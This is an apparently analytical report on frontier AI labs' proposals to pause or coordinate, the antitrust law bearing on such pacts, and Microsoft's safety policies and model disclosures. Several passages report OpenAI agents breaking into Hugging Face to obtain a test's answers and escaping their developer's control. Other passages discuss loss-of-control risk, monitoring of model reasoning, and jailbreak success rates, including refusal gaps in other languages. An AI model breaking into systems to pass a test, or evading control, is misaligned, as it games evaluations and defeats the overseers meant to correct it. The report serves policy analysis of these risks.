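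The scheme's biggest gap is that Alaga and Schuett don't settle how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. OpenAI's two Astra models show why this is difficult. If their "Critical" rating for cybersecurity were the trigger, OpenAI would have had to stop work on them, and every other lab in the scheme would have had to pause any comparable model. If OpenAI's safeguards were enough to end the pause, the labs might not have had to pause at all. Labs would argue over each of these judgements with billions of dollars at stake.

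Some labs would also try to game the scheme. A leading lab could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and labs could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers, which would help with both problems. They also worry that labs might keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended, so the auditor would have to watch research as well as training runs.

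Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is easier to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined. A lab that had agreed to pause could still continue and pay the penalty, which might be small compared with the revenue from a new model. Alaga and Schuett propose tying penalties to revenue, but an auditor could only take the lab to court and, unlike a regulator, couldn't order it to stop.

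## May competing labs legally coordinate?

A contract between labs to pause together might itself be illegal, because US competition (antitrust) law is strict about rivals agreeing to hold back, even for good reasons. Amodei acknowledged this in his essay. He thought the government need not join the labs' safety talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such a waiver assures competitors that the government will not prosecute them for a specified kind of cooperation. Suleyman's request probably doesn't need one, but an agreement to slow down probably needs something stronger.

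### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only when separate parties agree on something, so a lab that delays a model on its own judgement doesn't break it. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, are illegal in themselves ("per se"). The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement exists, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms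 competition. The defendants then try to show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Private plaintiffs can sue without the government's permission and, if they prove a violation of either kind, can recover three times their losses (treble damages).

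Two Supreme Court cases show how an exchange of information can become illegal. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent a central office detailed reports of their sales, output and stocks. The office circulated the figures and urged members not to overproduce, and the Court found a violation. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), a trade association circulated average costs and summaries of past sales that didn't identify individual companies, and the Court allowed it. Courts now generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. They worry most when a market has few sellers, as frontier AI does, the information concerns future plans, and each seller can tell which rival it describes.

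### Reporting separately to an evaluator

The antitrust risk is low if each lab separately lets METR test its models. A lab's contract with METR is an agreement, but METR doesn't sell AI models, and the contract leaves the lab free to compete.

Suleyman's stated proposal is closest to an arrangement in which labs disclose their capabilities to responsible third parties. He called it coordination, a word that worries antitrust lawyers, but labs could make these disclosures without communicating with one another. A joint promise to do so would be an agreement between competitors, which a court would probably judge under the rule of reason. The agreement should survive, since it wouldn't restrict what anyone could build or sell.

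The evaluator could pass commercially sensitive information between the labs. In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, competitors reach an understanding through a company they all deal with. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised one among book publishers to raise the price of e-books. If METR told OpenAI when Anthropic expected to finish its next model, both labs could face antitrust claims. Anthropic's separation of the embedded team from the rest of METR is therefore a sensible precaution.

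### Sharing safety findings with rivals

Labs take more legal risk when they talk to each other directly, but cybersecurity offers a useful precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing competition law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as attack signatures and ways to defend against attacks, but not prices, output or strategic plans.

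Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI. Sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defences resembles sharing cybersecurity information. Discussing models' capabilities, release dates or investment in training comes closer to violating antitrust law. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could fairly safely have told its rivals which software flaw its agents exploited, but telling them when it would finish the prototype's successor would have been much riskier.

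Information about capabilities is risky for competing labs to share with each other, so the legal position depends heavily on who receives it. Labs could give an evaluator the information Suleyman wants disclosed at little risk, but a rival could use it to adjust its own plans. Musk's peer review would raise this problem, because rivals would see an unreleased model and learn roughly when it was coming out.

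In cybersecurity, Congress has gone further than the 2014 statement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't protect exchanges about future competitive planning, and it wouldn't cover most findings about alignment or biological weapons. The Act could also lapse soon. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, though a defence bill that the House of Representatives has passed would extend it through 2035.

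Labs may want to turn shared findings into common standards, which is usually lawful. But as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a lab that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Other industries have abused safety standards in this way. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust liability. A standards body for AI would be easier to defend if smaller developers could take part and the leading labs couldn't outvote everyone else.

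### Agreeing on a pace

An agreement to limit the pace of development is by far the riskiest of the three. A court might treat it as a restriction on output and condemn it per se, without examining its effects. The labs would reply that they were still selling as much AI as customers wanted, and that judges have too little experience of safety pacts to apply the per se rule. Most courts would probably be interested in the second argument, but no lab could rely on it.

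The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court decided whether the alleged agreement was illegal. The government has therefore treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust matter, though the AI labs would be slowing a hazardous technology rather than a safeguard like pollution controls.

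Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

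The labs would have to argue that pacing makes competition work better. Customers want safe AI but can't easily judge how safe it is, so a common pace might give them a product that no lab would risk offering alone. This argument has some merit, but many of the people a rogue swarm would harm aren't customers of any lab, and antitrust law has no obvious way to count the benefit to them. A court would therefore find the main reason for pacing, preventing that harm, the hardest to accept.

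Monitoring makes the legal problem worse. Price-fixing cartels hold together by catching and punishing members who cheat, much as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so an effective monitoring scheme could become evidence that the labs had a pact. Under Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor scheme, each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, and all would promise to pause. That looks rather like a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a third party.

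Labs face much less legal risk if they ask the government to slow all of them down than if they agree among themselves to slow down. Courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If the law passed, each lab could simply obey it and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### The dispute over a waiver

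OpenAI was less worried than Anthropic. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety assurances. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared the talks to airlines helping each other with safety. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that Lehane argued collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption, which is a weaker claim than saying the labs didn't need one.

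Altman and Amodei could both have been right, because they were talking about different things. Under existing law, labs can improve their own safeguards and share information about threats, but an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI might not be legal.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic. On the day Lehane spoke, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the labs wanted protection from competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

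The Justice Department was more welcoming but made no commitments. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration. By September Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was running the division. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to address AI, and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

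By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow exemption.

Outside experts tend to think existing law leaves plenty of room for safety work. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, believes legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies could lawfully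 weigh lost competition against safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the respondents, so this is a collection of opinions more than a survey.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies to act, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind the Grok chatbot, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft isn't a defendant, although Suleyman had called for coordination four days earlier.

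The plaintiffs say subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that they object to the companies slowing down together, but not to any company doing so by itself. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case.

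The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other leaders' endorsements as acceptance, Lehane's remarks as confirmation, and the July statement by lab employees as a sign that the plan was forming earlier. As Stan notes, the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

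To get past an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. Their evidence goes beyond four executives independently reaching the same view. Amodei proposed collective limits, his rivals praised the proposal within hours, and three of the companies had already been talking. But Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit his company to anything, and Hassabis thought the details needed work. Nobody in these exchanges named a pace that all four would keep to. The three companies' weeks of talks may have covered only safety findings of the kind that labs can often share lawfully.

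The claim for damages looks weak to me because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay and would have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been by then. An injunction is more realistic because it requires only a threatened injury.

The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one, as evidence that the labs knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts gave that argument much weight, it would discourage companies from asking whether a plan was legal.

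There were no press reports of a ruling by early December 2026, so all of this remains allegation.

### The Accord's promise of regular meetings

Eleven days after the lawsuit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, agreeing, among other things, to meet regularly. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the meetings are meant to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". President Trump also signed, but his signature may not make the meetings legal.

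The Accord gives the labs almost no legal protection, because a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies hadn't followed that procedure. The Accord has even less legal backing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding".

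The clause may still help in practice. The Justice Department would find it embarrassing to prosecute companies merely for holding meetings that the president had endorsed, and the stated purpose gives the labs an innocent explanation for meeting. But the clause covers standards and best practices and doesn't mention pace. Private plaintiffs could argue that the meetings gave the labs opportunities to strike a deal. The usual precautions are a fixed agenda, minutes and a lawyer in the room.

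### Ways to get more protection

The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024, before the current dispute began, by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a defined area in which companies need not fear enforcement. The agencies had issued no replacement by July.

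The labs have several other options.

| Route | What it requires | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A written request describing a plan the labs haven't yet carried out | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states |
| New agency guidance | A policy statement from the Justice Department and FTC | Reassurance for any company that fits the description | Doesn't bind courts |
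| Registered research venture | Notice to both agencies within 90 days of the agreement | The rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages | Generally excludes limits on members' other research |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A presidential finding of a threat to national defence, and official supervision | A defence against government and private antitrust cases | The government has to run it |
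| New statutory exemption | An act of Congress | Whatever protection Congress chooses | Slow and politically difficult |

A Justice Department business review letter would suit a plan to share safety findings. In their request, the labs could describe what they planned to exchange, who would see it and what they would keep out. The respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce liked this option, though one asked for prompt replies. Judges may find official guidance persuasive even though it doesn't bind them. But the department gives these letters only for future conduct, so a letter wouldn't cover talks the labs had already held.

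The labs would need a law, not just a letter, for a pacing agreement. A waiver that bound only federal enforcers, which is how many people would understand Amodei's request, couldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing.

The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials run the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. This would be more intrusive than what Amodei proposed. It would also require the president, who has called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, to declare a threat to national defence.

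Congress could instead write a new exemption. Kitson describes a bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a limited exemption for sharing data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would help labs warn each other, but not agree on a pace of development. Hassabis's proposed regulator would probably also need legislation to coordinate a slowdown. He modeled it on a Wall Street body, and the securities laws behind that body have sometimes displaced antitrust law.

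States can also shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only under a clear state policy that officials actively supervise. The September letter in which state lawmakers urged labs to agree on a pacing framework falls far short of that standard.

On 3 December the Justice Department issued AI guidance, but it mostly concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' internal compliance. It creates no new legal obligations, and Smalley's (2026) report on it, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, mentions no antitrust relief.

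### The European Union

A deal made in California can also break EU law if it affects competition in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit or control "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission has punished competitors for restraining innovation. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

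Labs can send safety reports to the EU's AI Office under the AI Act without a problem under Article 101, because they are dealing with a regulator. An agreement to slow down would have to qualify for an exception, which requires that it bring real benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental agreements accept some benefits to wider society, provided that the consumers affected are among those who benefit. If the Commission took the same approach to AI, the labs could rely more on the safety argument in Brussels than in an American court. But an agreement that bound every leading lab to the same pace would have trouble meeting the last condition.

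## Does Microsoft do what Suleyman asks of others?

A lab can show its models to an outsider without a waiver or an agreement with its rivals, so Microsoft could have followed Suleyman's advice before he gave it, and it had begun to. By September 2026 it had testing agreements with the American and British institutes, a public policy on dangerous capabilities, and an unusually open technical report on its main reasoning model. But that report contains little about how dangerous the model might be, and the agreements don't show that either institute has tested the model.

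All of this concerns MAI models, which Microsoft AI trains itself. Microsoft also sells models made by OpenAI and others, but its policy on dangerous capabilities covers those only if Microsoft substantially retrains them.

### The rules Microsoft set for itself

That policy is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from February 2025 and which the company revised a year later. It grew out of voluntary promises that Microsoft and fifteen other labs made in May 2024. Microsoft tracks five capabilities:

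- helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks
- doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research
- undermining people's ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs at scale

Microsoft first screens its models with fairly inexpensive general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, on the theory that a model must be good at these before it can be dangerous. It runs them during and after pretraining, after later training and before release, and then at least every six months. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70%, which would rule out AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which Microsoft's own reasoning model scores 97%.

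A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screen gets a deeper assessment, although Microsoft gives no score that triggers one. Testers then try to get the model's best performance on the actual dangerous tasks, for example by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or running several copies together. They also consider how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, including freely downloadable models. Finally, they rate the model for each capability. The thresholds for cyberattacks and autonomy are roughly as follows.

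| Rating | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan an attack | Basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Partly automates low-level scams and the planning of simple attacks | Jobs of a few hours, with human help when something goes badly wrong |
| High | Gives attackers of low to medium skill real help with highly destructive attacks | Several days of general work, or nearly all coding at an expert's level |
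| Critical | Helps unskilled attackers exploit major flaws, or experts defeat hardened targets by new methods | The whole of AI research and development, far more cheaply than people |

Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs more security, more safeguards and a second assessment, and executives can approve its release only if the new rating is medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough. Its policy is more complete than Suleyman's public proposal, because his one-sentence definition of coordination didn't cover what should happen after a bad result. The policy's weakness is that Microsoft's executives make the final decision.

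Microsoft's policy is least detailed on loss of control, the danger that Suleyman's own example illustrates. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because their developer had lost control of them. Microsoft has no thresholds for this risk. It added loss of control and manipulation to its list of capabilities only in 2026, and is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the revisions as clarifications that "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so adding loss of control may not have changed much in practice yet.

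Microsoft promises to involve qualified third parties in evaluating its models, in ways that suit each model's risks. They may be allowed to query the model, or only to review tests that Microsoft has already run. Microsoft employees who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outsiders. The company also promises to publish a model's risk rating and the relevant evaluations, leaving out anything that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. All this would satisfy Suleyman's definition, but Microsoft would choose the responsible third party and decide how much it saw.

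### What Microsoft has disclosed about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI released its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* still listed it among the company's latest models in September.

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company built the model in enough detail that a rival could learn a good deal from it. It gives the architecture in detail, the number of parameters (about a trillion, of which some 35 billion are active at a time), the number of training tokens and the size of the cluster (around 8,000 Nvidia chips). By contrast, Anthropic doesn't show its models' architecture even to the METR staff who have desks in its offices.

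Microsoft AI also acknowledges in the report that the model "does not lead the field". It paid people to compare the model's answers with those of two Anthropic models. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45%. MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of its comparisons with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and lost 52%.

Microsoft AI's safety testing mostly measured whether the model refuses harmful requests. Testers tried to talk the model into breaking the rules in more than 2,170 scenarios, each with five to ten exchanges. In a separate set of automated tests, the most sophisticated attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% against Opus 4.6 and 32.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Independent testers found that the model would give answers in Yoruba, Khmer and several other languages that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft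 AI added training data in those languages, which closed much of the gap.

These are useful results, and a company that only wanted good publicity would have left some of them out. But refusal tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help out of a model, while Suleyman asked labs to disclose capability, which is how good that help would be. In its account of the independent testing, Microsoft AI puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release", and doesn't say there whether another team ran them. The company's own testers also left out the use of tools by agents, although Microsoft AI had trained the model to work as a coding agent and OpenAI's models were working as agents when they escaped.

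Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds almost nothing. The version of 2 June refers readers to the technical report for safety information and gives no rating for any of the five tracked capabilities. Under several headings, including the acceptable use policy and the summary of training data, a stock sentence says the provider hasn't supplied the information, which is odd because Microsoft is the provider. The model was then available only in a private preview, so the card may have been unfinished.

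There is a more interesting possible reason for the missing rating. Microsoft runs its first screen on models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which start at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and then by six. For MAI-Thinking-1, this gives

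6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴.

That is below both limits. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which might push the total past the European limit but almost certainly not past California's. Microsoft may therefore have had no duty, even under its own policy, to check this model for dangerous capabilities, though it could have done so anyway. That is defensible, since a model roughly as capable as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released, probably adds little danger. But it means that a company somewhat behind the frontier can follow its policy fully and still disclose almost none of what Suleyman wants disclosed.

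### Who tests Microsoft's models

Microsoft reached agreements with both government institutes months before Suleyman's interview. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, covers Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and test in classified settings, and developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The British agreement is more about research. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* promises work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, on safeguards, and on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

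Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says both agreements include work to test the company's frontier models. None of the three announcements names an MAI model that either institute has tested. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, but the announcement doesn't identify the developers. The announcements don't mention an embedded evaluator at Microsoft AI.

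The institutes' independence also matters. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In Britain, Microsoft helps to fund AISI's Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for about 60 research projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Funding other people's research is very different from paying for one's own evaluation, but AISI should probably mention Microsoft's funding if it ever reports on an MAI model.

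Microsoft also uses private testers. In the year to June 2026, it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It is setting up a network of outside testers that includes 18 universities. Microsoft therefore shows its AI systems to many outsiders, but it is harder for the public to find out what they concluded about any particular model.

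In November Microsoft (2026) announced the AI Transparency Initiative, with more than 40 partners including Adobe, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. It is meant to let businesses that use AI agents reconstruct what an agent did between a request and its outcome, and check the agent's account of its own behaviour. This could help after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But it gives customers evidence about deployed models, so it would not help a government find out what an unreleased model can do.

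### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which was Suleyman's reason for talking to Fortune, is mostly about how models should behave. The draft is 37 pages long, as Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code ranks above the instructions of the business that deploys a model, and those rank above the user's instructions.

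Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* describes Microsoft's rules on human control in full. A model must let people interrupt, correct or shut it down. It may not set its own goals, expand its access, get around the limits of its environment, hide its actions from human auditors or keep working after its authorisation runs out. A model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

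A model that obeyed these rules wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face for the answers to a test, because under the draft a model in that position should accept a low score. The difficulty is getting a model to obey. Microsoft AI hasn't trained its current models on the Code, and the draft isn't evidence that such training would work.

Microsoft also says it won't let its models reason or communicate with other agents in ways that people can't readily understand. The aim is to let researchers or automated systems monitor them, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). This commitment would probably help an outside evaluator more than anything else in the draft. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning, for example, depended on that reasoning being readable. Readable reasoning can still mislead, because a model's written steps don't always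 match how it reached its answer. Microsoft accepts that its restrictions may make its models less capable, autonomous or general, which is a real concession from a company trying to catch up.

Microsoft is building a set of tests, called Humanist AI Evaluations, to check whether models follow the Code. The tests are based on 15 behaviours, such as transparency and support for people's autonomy, each divided into smaller traits that a grader can score. In one scenario, a user stops a file transfer, and the model should stop but not undo what it has already done unless the user asks. In another, a lonely user wants an emotional bond, and the model should be clear that it is an AI. InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft produced with MAI-Thinking-1. These conversations are very different from hundreds of agents working on a network for days, and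 Microsoft has asked the public how the Code should deal with groups of agents.

The rules in these accounts bind the models but barely change the company's duties to outsiders. The ban on hiding actions from auditors, for example, would stop a model from deleting its logs, but Microsoft could keep those logs to itself and comply fully, since the auditors might all be its own staff. Microsoft does promise safety evaluations and reviews before and after deployment, but that doesn't commit it to sharing the results with anyone else. A published Code does help outsiders by giving them a standard to test against. An evaluator with access to an MAI model could check whether it stops when told to, which a report on capabilities alone wouldn't show.

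Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment, which should have ended around 26 October. It plans to publish what it learned and a revised Code by the end of the year, and to use the revised Code in training from 2027. The press had reported no outcome by early December. One of the consultation's questions was how to "accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft called this perhaps the most important question of all, two days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down.

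### Suleyman's earlier position on audits

Suleyman already believed in outside checks when he joined Microsoft from Inflection in March 2024. In 2023 he wanted mandatory audits and government licences for powerful models. That July, Inflection and Microsoft were among the companies that promised the White House they would have outsiders test their models before release and would report publicly on what the models could do.

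The request he made to Fortune is weaker than the one he made in 2023. A company that discloses its capabilities can choose what to show, instead of having an auditor decide what to inspect. A licensing authority can also refuse a licence, but Suleyman did not say his responsible third party could refuse anything. Nothing he has said establishes why he asked for less. He may just have been brief with Fortune, since he spoke in favour of regulation on CNBC four days later. The proposal may have had to be mild for all the top labs to accept it, or running a division of one of the world's largest companies may have made him more cautious.

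### Would Microsoft gain if the leaders slowed down?

An obvious objection to Suleyman's call is that Microsoft AI is behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent an extra six months making their next models safe, while Microsoft AI trained at full speed because its models were too weak for any limit to apply, Microsoft AI would close part of the gap without inventing anything. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is behind often prefers to keep racing even when it knows the leader has paused.

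The objection is weaker for disclosure, which is what Suleyman requested. A lab that tells a government institute how well its model can hack gives up some time and secrecy, but it needn't delay its next model by much. Microsoft wouldn't see the results unless somebody published them. It hardly needs OpenAI's, because its contract gives it rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it would learn more from Google's. Microsoft also has less to lose from disclosure than the leaders, since an evaluator would find fewer alarming abilities in MAI-Thinking-1 than in GPT-6.2 Astra.

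Suleyman was also reluctant to endorse a slowdown, which would be odd if he hoped to profit from one. Digital Trends reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed Amodei's view that capabilities are outrunning safety work the day before. Suleyman could easily have gone as far as Nadella, but he avoided taking a side on pacing.

Microsoft also makes a lot of money when other labs do well. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The following month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A slowdown that reduced the value of those deals by even a tenth would probably cost Microsoft more than its own models could earn by catching up. This is an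 inference from the size of the contracts, and it assumes a slowdown would hurt the leading labs' business, which isn't certain.

However, Microsoft's interests differ somewhat from those of Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman runs, which builds the company's own models. The division trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without copying the outputs of other companies' models, and calls its method a "hill-climbing machine" for rapid improvement. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's models, so it may be building its own in order to depend on OpenAI less. If so, Suleyman could gain from a delay at OpenAI even if it cost Microsoft's shareholders money. This is again an inference from his position, and none of his quoted remarks shows that he thinks this way.

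His record counts somewhat in his favour. People usually accuse large companies of wanting licences because small competitors can't afford the paperwork, and Inflection was one of the smaller labs when he campaigned for licensing. But Inflection was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so both then and now he has argued for checks on powerful AI as a challenger.

Microsoft's defenders could fairly say that it would have to obey any rule that covers every lab, such as a duty to report on any model above a fairly low level of capability. But rules that start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would bind the leading labs now and might not bind Microsoft AI until it trained a larger model, because MAI-Thinking-1 may fall below both thresholds. That advantage might not last long, since its next large model could easily cross the European limit. Microsoft also hasn't signed the White House Accord, which is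 voluntary.

Disclosure to a competent outsider would be just as useful even if Suleyman had something to gain from proposing it. The more practical complaint is that Microsoft hasn't led by example. It could publish a rating for MAI-Thinking-1 on each of the capabilities for which it has thresholds, and say whether CAISI or AISI has tested the model and what they found. It could also promise to give one of them its next reasoning model to test before release, and report publicly on the result. Because the model's abilities are modest, this would take little effort, and Microsoft wouldn't need to wait for any other lab.

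## What have labs and governments done since?

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already coordinating when Suleyman said it was time for the top labs to do so. They were talking to each other, but Suleyman had asked labs to talk to third parties. Kitson's account of Lehane's briefing doesn't include details of what the three labs had exchanged or agreed.

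Over the next eleven weeks, labs opened up somewhat to outsiders, and two held back their own models. None publicly promised a rival that it would slow down.

| Date | Step | Kind of step | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | OpenAI discloses its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Coordination between labs | No |
| Late September | The US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Coordination between governments | Unclear |
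| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | One company acting alone | No |
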